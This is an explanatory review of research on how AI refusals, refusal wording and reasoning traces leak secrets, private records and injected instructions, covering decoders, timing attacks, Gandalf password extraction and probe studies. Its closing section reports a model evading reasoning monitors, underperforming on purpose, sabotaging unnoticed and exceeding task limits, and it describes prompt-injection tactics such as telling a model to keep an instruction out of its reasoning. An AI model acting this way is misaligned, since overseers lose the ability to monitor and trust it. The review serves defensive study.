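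|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.655 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.543 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0 |

Only equal rates prevent a caller who keeps asking from adding up small leaks. A clinic that stops at 80% would still be exposed to this, even though most of the benefit comes before the rates are equal.

If 1% of the names that callers ask about have a record, refusing at the same rate whether or not a record exists raises the overall share of refusals from about 11% to 95%. Nearly all of the extra refusals go to people asking about somebody with no record, who would otherwise have received a true and harmless "no".

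The assistant needs to refuse uniformly only when a question could expose a record. It can decline every question about whether a named person is a patient and still give the opening hours or explain how to book an appointment. The clinic should decide which questions to refuse by the kind of question, not by what is in the files, for the same reason that a simulatable auditor does. Uniform refusal is much less practical when harmless and revealing questions look alike, because the assistant then has to decline both.

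Equal refusal rates don't protect against an eavesdropper who wants to know what a user asked. That protection requires refusals to take as long as answers. Delaying the refusal isn't enough on the servers that Song and colleagues studied, because the eavesdropper detects when the server generates text, not when the user receives it. The server would have to keep computing after finishing the refusal. With Llama, that could mean 90 seconds or more of computing for a one-line reply, though Song and colleagues' setup was unusually slow, so the waste would normally be smaller. Rounding every reply up to one of a few standard lengths might waste less computing. This would hide refusals among short answers but still separate them from long ones.

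Song and colleagues didn't test either of these. They tested padding that keeps the amount of memory a program accesses constant. In a synthetic test, it cut the balanced accuracy of an attacker who had retrained against it from 0.96 to 0.47, no better than guessing. But the padding would not by itself hide how long a reply takes, and they haven't fully measured its overhead. Another defence, which leaves the replies unchanged, is to have the two customers' programs use separate memory controllers, the parts of the machine that handle memory traffic. This reduced the slowdown that the eavesdropper relies on from 336 billionths of a second to 0.3, but it gives the operator fewer places to put each customer's work.

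## What the wording of a refusal gives away

Even if the clinic's assistant declines every question about whether a named person is a patient, its wording can give the answer away. If it replies "I'm not allowed to tell you that Mr Ames had an appointment on Tuesday", the caller learns that Mr Ames is a patient.

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) found refusals of this kind while testing how well models protect company data. A protected value is information in the model's context that its instructions forbid it to disclose. Here the protected values were company names on a certificate of origin, a trade document. Lee and Lee ran 20 adversarial tasks five times each on nine configurations: four Claude models, four OpenAI models and the small open model Qwen3 8B, each in its own software. In every trial, the model could see the protected value, and a written instruction was the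 only safeguard. They excluded five trials in which a model other than the one requested had answered, leaving 895.

The final answer contained a protected value in 52 of the 895 trials. The model complied in 25 of these, and in the other 27 it quoted the value while refusing the request. An earlier run in a less isolated setup produced 39 leaks, 24 of them in refusals, so the split doesn't appear to be due to chance. A test that scored every refusal as safe would have missed about half of the leaks.

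We can't calculate how often a refusal leaks from these figures, because Lee and Lee don't report how many of the 895 replies were refusals. If 800 were, the rate would be a little over 3%. The average would also describe few of the models well, because a few configurations produced most of the leaks and three produced none. In a separate run, Qwen3 8B leaked in 47 of its 60 adversarial trials (78%), while the rest leaked in 9 of 159 (6%). Lee and Lee warn against using the results to rank models, since the configurations differed in their tools, how they received their instructions and how many turns they could take.

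A quoted value is at least easy to catch, because a program can search each reply for it before the user sees the reply. But the program's own message would have to look like every other refusal.

### Bare refusals and refusals that give reasons

Most refusals contain no secret, but their wording can still reveal what the user asked for. Li and colleagues sorted the refusals from their 16 models by stated reason. The replies in this table are invented refusals to write the text message from the parking authority.

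| Reason given | Example | What a reader of the reply alone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Almost nothing |
| Lack of ability | "I can't send text messages." | The request involved a text message |
| The provider's rules | "My guidelines don't let me help with impersonation." | Which rule applied |
| Ethics | "Posing as a parking authority to get your neighbour's card number is fraud." | Most of the request |

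Li and colleagues designed these categories to study how refusals affect users, not what refusals disclose. How much a refusal discloses probably depends less on the type of reason it gives than on how specific it is. "Fraud hurts people" is also an ethical reason, but it would fit thousands of requests. The taxonomy labels request-specific material before the refusal an "explanatory preface" and a general moral remark a "statement of principle". Most of the models gave ethical reasons, but it's harder to say how often their replies were specific, because the judge model's labels for explanatory prefaces agreed only moderately with human labels (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

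A fixed template, the same text for every refused input, shows only that the request was refused. It isn't evidence that the main model read the request, because a filter could have sent it. A reply that mentions the neighbour and the card number is much better evidence, since whatever wrote it must have had those details. The model registered at least the details it mentions, and it may have registered more, even if the reply is short.

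A specific refusal can also show that the model misread the request. For example, a model asked how to kill the lights might reply that it can't help with hurting anyone.

A user learns nothing new when a refusal repeats her own request, but someone who sees only the replies, such as a colleague with access to a log, could learn a lot about it. When the refused instruction was injected, the user may be the person who benefits most from the details. The woman with the email assistant never saw the line about her invoice, so "I skipped an instruction to forward your latest invoice" is more useful to her than "I can't help with that".

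### Admitting or denying that there is a secret

When someone asks a model for a secret, it can refuse in a way that admits the secret exists, or it can deny having one. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them never to reveal it, and then asked for it directly in five ways. They repeated this with four different numbers, and none of the 160 replies disclosed the number. Some models acknowledged that they had confidential instructions, while others replied with something like "I don't have a secret code".

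A refusal can acknowledge a secret without harm if everybody already knows the secret exists, as a bank's customers know that their cards have PINs. But for a clinic, the existence of a patient's record is itself secret, and "I can't discuss Mr Ames's record" reveals that he has one.

Denials, like refusals, conceal whether a model has a secret only if they are equally common with and without one. Suppose a model has a secret half the time. When it has one, it denies this in 70% of conversations and admits it in the rest. When it has none, it always denies having one. A single admission then proves the model has a secret, while a denial lowers the probability of a secret only from 50% to about 41%. Fairoze and colleagues' models had a secret in every test, so the results can't show how they would have answered without one.

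A model that always denied having a secret would protect it, but would give a false answer to anyone who sincerely asked whether it had confidential instructions. Always giving a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that a secret exists, would protect the secret equally well and be true.

### Messages that show which safeguard acted

Gandalf is a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) describes a research version with several kinds of defence. On some levels, only the chatbot's instructions protect the password. Another level adds a program that blocks the reply if it contains the password, or if the player's message contains "password" or "secret". A third kind uses a second model to judge the exchange. When either check blocks a reply, the player gets a ready-made refusal instead.

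The strictest instructions also prescribe fixed phrases. If the chatbot suspects that a player wants the password, it must reply "I believe you are trying to ask me for the password" and decline. If the player wants to see its instructions, it must reply "I apologise, I cannot do that". A player who gets either reply can tell which rule the model applied. If the filters use different wording, the player can also tell that the refusal came from the model rather than a filter.

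A block by the password-matching program can also show a player that her message got past the model's own instructions. If her message contains neither forbidden word and the program still blocks the reply, the model must have written the password, even though she doesn't see it. The program can confirm a guess too, because it blocks replies that contain the right word and lets through replies that contain a wrong one.

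Gandalf can't show how much these clues help an attacker, because the game also hints at the defence on each level and lets players check their guesses in a separate box. Pfister and colleagues still treat the refusal message as feedback that attackers can use to improve their next attempt. They also note that when the defence is inside the model, it can be hard to tell whether the defence detected an attack, so they needed a classifier to pick out the refusals.

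Using the same message for every safeguard would hide which one caused the refusal, but honest users would have less idea what to change. Some providers deliberately give more specific messages, as Anthropic does when it names the policy area behind a block. A service could record that label privately and show the user a standard message, but developers who build on the service may need the label too.

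A service can also limit how many refusals an attacker sees. Pfister and colleagues simulated a rule that ends a session after three blocked messages, and applied it to attacks that had got past each of their defences. The rule stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past the combined defence. It would also shut out some ordinary users who triggered the filters by mistake.

### Secret numbers recovered from other replies

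A safeguard can change replies that aren't refusals. Pfister and colleagues found that the strictest instructions shortened the chatbots' answers to ordinary questions. If such changes depend on the secret itself, someone can learn about it without asking for it.

Fairoze and colleagues tested this with the same eight models that had refused all 160 direct requests. They gave each model a new secret number and an ordinary task, such as listing random numbers, writing a recipe or making up a quiz. For each model they trained a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret from the replies. They could produce the training examples themselves by choosing secrets and recording the model's replies. They tested the decoder on replies left out of its training.

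The best decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini, where a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. For eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of Gemini's digits right, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable about secrets of four or more digits.

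The four-digit result is more impressive because the decoder had seen all the two-digit test secrets in training but hardly any of the four-digit ones. Opus reached 44% with fixed requests, and 82% only when each new request depended on the digits recovered so far. Collecting the training replies for that version would cost about $5,000 at list prices, though the same decoder could then be used against any user of the model.

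These are all best cases, mostly from requests for lists of random numbers with as many digits as the secret, which few people ask an assistant for. Recipes, quizzes and other open-ended writing leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

Fairoze and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 178 requests from real chatbot users and a one-digit secret. They removed every digit from the replies before decoding, so the decoders had to rely on features like length and style. The decoders still identified the secret 61% of the time for Opus and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, against 10% by chance. When the secrets were shuffled as a control, the decoders did no better than guessing. So everyday replies can carry some information, though the secret in this test was only one digit.

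The models leaked because the number and the instruction to protect it were in their context, and refusing to state the number left both there. The refusals didn't cause these leaks, since the direct requests and the ordinary tasks were separate conversations.

### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to what they call suppression: a model that must not reveal 42 also avoids writing 42 in a list of random numbers. Imagine a model that picks two-digit numbers evenly from 00 to 99 but never writes its secret. After $n$ numbers, the expected count of other values that are missing by chance is

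$$99 \times \left(\tfrac{98}{99}\right)^n$$

The expected number of other values still missing is about 13 after 200 numbers, so the secret is one of roughly 14 candidates. After 1,000 numbers it is about 0.004, so the secret is almost certainly the only value missing.

Among real models, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided its secret almost completely, but Opus still wrote its secret at 37% of the chance rate. In a few hundred numbers, a reduction that size would be an unreliable clue, so the decoder is probably also picking up other changes. GPT-5.4 avoided its secret slightly more than Opus did but leaked less, which also suggests that other changes matter.

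There is good evidence that the leak is specific to the protected value. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context, the decoders for four models recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but recovered the other numbers only about as often as chance. Across all eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more. That correlation comes mainly from the difference between models that leak and models that don't, so it can't explain why some leaky models leak more than others.

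If avoidance causes the leak, a sterner instruction might make it worse. The table gives the percentage of digits the decoder got right for two-digit secrets under different instructions (10% is chance).

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short line | Note in a memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 70 | 69 | 66 |

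For Opus and GPT-5.4, replies under the longest and strictest policy leaked the most. The decoder was trained only on replies under the standard instruction, which may partly explain its low scores in the last two columns. A decoder trained on the replies in those columns might do better. Unfamiliar replies can't explain the rise from 43 to 64, since the formal policy was also new to the decoder. Each figure comes from one run with only ten secrets, so I'd put little weight on the exact sizes.

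The leak was also smaller in a more realistic setting, where the secret was one line in a memory file among other numbers. The decoder recovered Gemini's two-digit secret 60% of the time but Opus's only 3%. With four digits, it recovered 1.2% of Gemini's secrets and 0.3% of Opus's. Both rates are well above chance but far below the 82% in the best case.

Personal facts can leak in a similar way. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus random selections from 15 facts about an invented user and had it write ordinary messages. A trained classifier then judged whether each fact had been in the context. With false alarms at 2.4% for both methods, the classifier found 14% of the facts that were present, while a judge model that looked only for facts repeated in the text found 8%. In one work email, the classifier detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which the email never mentioned.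 The gain is modest, and the test covered a single user profile.

### Secret words in stories and jokes

Holtzman and West (*Can You Keep a Secret?*, 2026) looked for leaks that can be detected without a trained decoder. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A guesser, usually the same model, then read two stories with different secrets and picked the one whose secret was a given word. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

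No story contained its secret word, but the guesser chose correctly 79% of the time for Llama 4, 78% for Opus 4.6 and 64% to 78% for three other models. When the secret was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A score of 79% gives only about a quarter of a bit of information per choice, and the guesser was already given the word to look for. Naming the word without being given it was harder, though Opus did so in 14 of 30 trials, with up to 20 guesses in each. Randomly sampled nouns leaked less than the researchers' own list, with a top score of 70%.

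Short jokes didn't leak the secret, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets, and a reply that doesn't change with the secret can't reveal it. Jokes with setups several paragraphs long did leak on some models, so length and freedom seem to matter more than humour.

Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme connected with the secret. Scores fell below 50% for six of the seven models, down to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4. A reader who knows about the instruction can reverse the guesses and be right 75% of the time for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4, so the low scores don't mean the secret is protected. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. The instruction did make the exact word much harder to name, and correct answers fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2.

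Sonnet 4.6 leaked a secret word in a different way. When told to hide its word, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse". A reader of the other stories could have worked out the secret word from the lighthouse's absence.

The two studies seem to disagree about secrecy instructions. Stricter instructions made numbers easier to recover on some models, but telling a model to keep its word secret made its stories less revealing than not mentioning secrecy. The score fell by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet. A plausible explanation is that a word in the context draws the story towards its subject, so an instruction that pushes the story away from that subject helps until it pushes too far. A random number has no subject to draw a list towards, so the instruction mostly creates a gap in the list. Neither study tested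 this explanation.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

A model can't reveal a secret it never receives, either by quoting it or by wording an answer to avoid it. Lee and Lee built a gateway that removes protected fields from a document before the model receives it. The protected names reached the model in all 105 test cases without the gateway and in none with it. In tests with all nine configurations, no answer leaked a protected value, and the models completed ordinary tasks as often as they did without the gateway.

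The gateway works only on named fields. It missed all seven further cases in which the protected value appeared somewhere else, such as in free text. A clinic's notes are mostly free text, so the clinic would probably have to keep whole files away from an assistant that talks to callers. An assistant that needs a card number to pay a bill is harder to protect, though it could have a separate program make the payment without showing it the number.

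### Refusals that repeat an injected instruction

Quoting like this could also spread an attack. Suppose the email assistant's summary includes the address and the line "One message said to forward your latest invoice to this address, which I haven't done". If the summary goes to a second agent that drafts replies, that agent also reads the attacker's instruction, which now comes from the woman's own assistant instead of a stranger.

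None of the experiments described above tested whether a second agent would act on such a line, or measured how often refusals quote injected instructions. Lee and Lee come closest. They describe a limitation of their own design but didn't measure it. An agent allowed to see a protected value can pass it to a sub-agent in a message, which their access checks don't inspect. A quoted instruction could presumably be passed on the same way.

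The quotation might be harmless, because "which I haven't done" is also a warning. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, short warnings made some models much better at resisting attacks. But a program that shortens the summary could drop the warning and keep the instruction. A filter that reacts to particular words would also react to them inside a refusal.

A tester could measure what quoting the instruction adds by giving the second agent several versions of the same summary and comparing how often it forwards the invoice. One version would quote the instruction, one would describe it without the address, one would mention only a skipped message, and one would have a neutral sentence instead. Until someone has run this test on a given system, its developer can show the quotation to the user and pass only a fixed code to the next agent.

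## What reasoning written before a refusal gives away

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this trace can reveal much more than the refusal that follows. Suppose the email assistant is a reasoning model. Before summarising the morning's messages, it might write "One email asks me to forward the latest invoice. The user didn't ask for that, so I'll ignore it." The summary could then look ordinary, but someone who reads the trace can see that the model noticed the instruction and declined to follow it in that same run.

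A trace can also show that a model had started writing the answer it withheld, which is hard to tell from hidden states. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a case where Qwen3-8B set out detailed ways to do what a user had asked in its reasoning, then refused. People who ask for a method don't usually supply it, so the model must have produced at least part of the answer itself.

The model's reasoning trace is part of its input when it writes the refusal, so the trace can influence the refusal as well as record what came before it.

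### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

A chat model has to choose between refusing and answering when it writes its first word. A reasoning model could decide before its reasoning trace begins, partway through, or at the end. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi looked for that point in four open models. Three learned to reason by distillation, which is training on text that a larger model wrote. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning that included practice in reasoning about safety policies.

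The experiment used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and each sampled answer received a score from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Suppose half the answers follow a reasoning trace that always leads to a score of 0, and the other half follow one that always leads to 1. The standard deviation of all the scores is then 0.5, but it is zero among the answers that follow either trace. The larger this drop, the more the outcome depends on which trace the model wrote. In all four models, fixing the trace made the outcome much less variable. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

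That result is partly unavoidable, because a finished trace often ends with the model's conclusion. So Yamaguchi and colleagues also cut traces off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. They did this for two of the models, using 32 prompts per model for which different traces had led to different outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became gradually more settled as the trace went on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the distilled models, it was often settled after the first sentence.

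For one request about a crime, the model refused in all 15 continuations when its reasoning opened by noting that someone was asking about the crime. When the reasoning opened with a sentence of similar meaning that addressed the question directly, the average compliance score was 0.98. On a second model distilled from the same teacher, the same two openings scored 0.13 and 1.00. No simple rule about phrasing explains the difference, because a third opening also addressed the question directly but scored only 0.18 on the first model.

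In such cases, the paragraphs of apparent deliberation after the first sentence don't determine whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. They can't be sure that distillation is the cause, because GPT-OSS-20B is also the larger model. The test also covers only prompts on which the model wavered, so when a model refuses a prompt after every trace, it can't show whether the model decided before it began to reason.

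The decision to refuse also seems harder to isolate in the hidden states of a reasoning model. Erasing a refusal direction made all four reasoning models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered the four models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

### The refusal cliff

A model can also show signs of an upcoming refusal throughout its reasoning and then comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to predict from one hidden state whether a model would refuse, then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

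In models that often complied with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens. These are mostly template tokens that close the reasoning and are the same in every conversation. Related models with better safety training had about the same scores before that point but showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models that often complied recognise harmful requests and then suppress the refusal.

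The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because a refusal probe should score low just before a model complies. The high scores before the drop matter more, but their meaning depends on what the probe learned. Its refused examples were all harmful requests and its answered examples were ordinary chat, so it may have learned to detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. If so, these models register harm throughout their reasoning and never come close to refusing, but under either interpretation they recognize the harm before they comply.

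Interventions provide better evidence of suppression. Yin and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the success rate of harmful requests to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop in the refusal score smaller and refusals more frequent, so something in the later reasoning seems to contribute to compliance.

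Probe readings taken one token at a time may be unreliable. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for harmful answers on seven reasoning models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score from a probe that read single tokens changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. When that probe read only the last token, its average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.925 for a probe that kept the strongest signals from the whole trace.

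Yin and colleagues used single-token readings, so their curve for any one reply is probably unreliable. But random noise would tend to cancel out over many prompts, and it wouldn't explain a drop that recurs at the same tokens in some models and not in others. The drop is probably real as an average pattern, but probably can't be used to pinpoint when a particular model switched to refusing.

In the same study, averaged over the seven models, predictions of a harmful answer kept improving as the probe read more of the trace, whereas predictions of mistakes in mathematics were already close to their best after the first 5%. The steady improvement for harmful answers looks more like the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B than a decision in the opening sentence. It doesn't rule out an early decision, though, because an outcome can be fixed before a probe can detect it.

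### Harmful content behind a safe answer

Several groups now judge the reasoning trace and the answer separately, because a test of the answer alone would score Qwen3-8B's refusal as safe. The instructions for two automated judges, *ReasoningShield* (2025) and *GuardTrace-VL* (2025, which also handles images), include a warning that the reasoning may already have exposed harmful content even if the model then refuses.

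Wu and colleagues had four models respond to 1,993 prompts, about 57% of them unsafe, and kept 5,000 pairs of reasoning traces and answers. Three other models labelled each trace and answer by majority vote, marking 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. Given these totals, anywhere from 1% to 46% of the pairs could combine an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Two of the four models were versions with their refusals removed, so even an exact count wouldn't give the rate for ordinary models.

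Harmful passages in a trace can be hard to find. Wu and colleagues tested 18 programs that screen text for unsafe content, and most did worse on traces than on prompts or answers. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes traces in which the model briefly considers an unsafe idea before turning to a safe reply, and warns that one score for the whole trace may miss that idea. *HarmThoughts* (2026) therefore labels harmful behaviour within the trace, using 16 categories.

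*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how often a model's trace and answer differ in safety, and counts a trace as safe if a judge finds the whole trace safe or if any sentence in it recognises the danger. If a model wrote "this is harmful", described the method anyway and then refused, both its trace and its answer would count as safe. This definition may be reasonable for studying whether models act on what they recognise, but it would miss content that a reader of the trace could use.

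Models with equally safe answers can differ in how safe their reasoning is. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its 671-billion-parameter model was about as safe overall as leading models but had significantly safer reasoning. Its developers trained it for this, so the comparison doesn't show how much models without such training differ.

### Private records behind a withheld answer

The rates for private data are clearer, because a program can search a trace for a known number. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models three invented personal records and a rule that the user could see only her own. The settings included a hospital's patient portal and a tax office, and the requests were in six languages. In one example, the open Swiss model Apertus 8B wrote another patient's social security number in its reasoning, then wrote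 that it had to refuse politely, and did so.

Across the four model families that could reason, 3–49% of complete replies leaked protected data in the reasoning trace but not in the answer. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 8B leaked less in its answers (42%, down from 55%), but 65% of its replies leaked data in either the reasoning or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked data in its answers but still exposed records in half of its replies, while Gemma 4 31B exposed them in only 3%. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning didn't significantly help any model.

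These percentages are shares of all complete replies, but someone who has just received a safe answer would want to know how likely it is that the trace leaked. For Qwen3 8B, the answer leaked nothing in 58% of replies, and 23% of all replies leaked only in the trace, so that chance is about 40% (23/58).

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gives counts for agents that could reach a sensitive conclusion by combining fragments of private information. Its four models produced 4,000 pairs of traces and answers:

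| | Answer leaked | Answer didn't leak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace leaked | 2,855 | 440 |
| Trace didn't leak | 402 | 303 |

Only 743 answers didn't reveal the conclusion, and 440 of them (59%) followed a trace that contained it. Neither the 59% nor the 40% is a rate for refusals, because an answer can also avoid leaking by leaving something out or changing the subject. The studies don't report how often a trace leaks when the answer is an explicit refusal.

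The 402 leaks that appeared only in the answer show that an answer can leak even when the trace doesn't. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) supports this with 200 leaks labelled by type, half from traces and half from answers. In the traces, models tended to use private data freely and repeatedly once they had it, despite instructions to be discreet. The leaks in answers had more varied causes, and in 10.9% of them the model seemed to think it could disclose the data simply because someone had asked.

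### Full traces, summaries and hidden reasoning

How much of this reasoning reaches the user depends on what the developer shows. Anyone who runs an open model such as Qwen3 or Olmo 3 can read the full trace. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the trace. A company that builds an application on a reasoning model can also hide both.

If the clinic's assistant displayed its full trace, a caller could read whatever the model had copied from his neighbour's file, even if the assistant then refused his request. An attacker can also learn from a full trace which rule stopped him. But the trace might be the only sign to the woman with the email assistant that someone had tried to get her invoices.

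A summary of a model's reasoning can still contain the secret. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) told models to protect a password. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers almost never revealed it to unauthorized users, but the reasoning summaries returned by Google's developer API often did. The model is older, and newer summaries may leak less. Summaries also omit details, so one that doesn't mention an injected instruction is poor evidence that the full trace didn't mention it.

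Hiding the reasoning trace prevents the user from reading the secret there, but the reasoning can still affect the reply she sees. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and for 25% of those who didn't, and it answered "no" for most people in the second group. The model had looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before refusing. If half the people in the records have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a given person has one from 50% to 75%, even if nobody sees the trace. A simulatable auditor avoids this leak by deciding whether to refuse without looking at the data.

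A hidden reasoning trace may also stay in the conversation. In another test, Otroshi Shahreza removed the protected record after the model's first reply but left the earlier reasoning in place, then asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The other five models did so in 2 of 398 combined. A developer who deletes a refused exchange should therefore delete its reasoning too.

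Hidden reasoning might make refusals harder to detect from timing. A long trace makes a one-line refusal take longer to generate, so an eavesdropper might confuse it with an answer. But if a model reasons longer about some requests than others, the delay could reveal something about the request. Song and colleagues tested a timing attack on ordinary chat models, so their results don't show which effect would be larger.

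### What a trace leaves out

When a trace mentions the injected instruction or the neighbour's diagnosis, the model must have registered it, unless it guessed luckily. A trace that doesn't mention it is much weaker evidence that the model missed it, because the model may have processed the text without writing about it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the trace and the answer differed in harmfulness in 3–12% of replies, depending on the model and dataset. They describe these mismatches mainly as harmful answers after safe-looking traces. Probes on the hidden states caught only about 40% of the mismatches, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

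It takes separate evidence to show that a reason given in a trace caused the refusal. If a model writes "this would be fraud, so I must refuse", it has connected the request with fraud, but it might have refused anyway. To test this, a researcher could adapt Yamaguchi and colleagues' method by cutting the trace just before that sentence, letting the model continue many times, and comparing the continuations that mention fraud with those that don't. If nearly all the continuations in both groups end in refusal, the sentence probably didn't cause the refusal.

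Traces may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

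According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI measured how often its models could alter their reasoning when instructed, using more than 13,000 tasks. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra did so 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In some simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote only tool calls and no reasoning. Even an informative trace may not predict whether a model will hold back. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them.

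OpenAI adds that most of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It also reports that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the trend seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

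A change in model design could make reasoning traces reveal less, even if no model tries to conceal anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass hidden states through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts it quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

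None of the tests of Astra involved refusals, so they don't show that it misstates why it refuses. But they do affect what we can infer when its trace leaves something out. An attacker could add "don't mention this in your reasoning" to the instruction in the email, and a model that can control its trace is better able to comply with that request, even if it never forwards the invoice. OpenAI says Astra resists injected instructions much better than Sol, which should make this less likely to work. Still, if Astra's trace doesn't mention the invoice instruction, that is weaker evidence that it missed the instruction than the same omission would be from GPT-5.5 Thinking.
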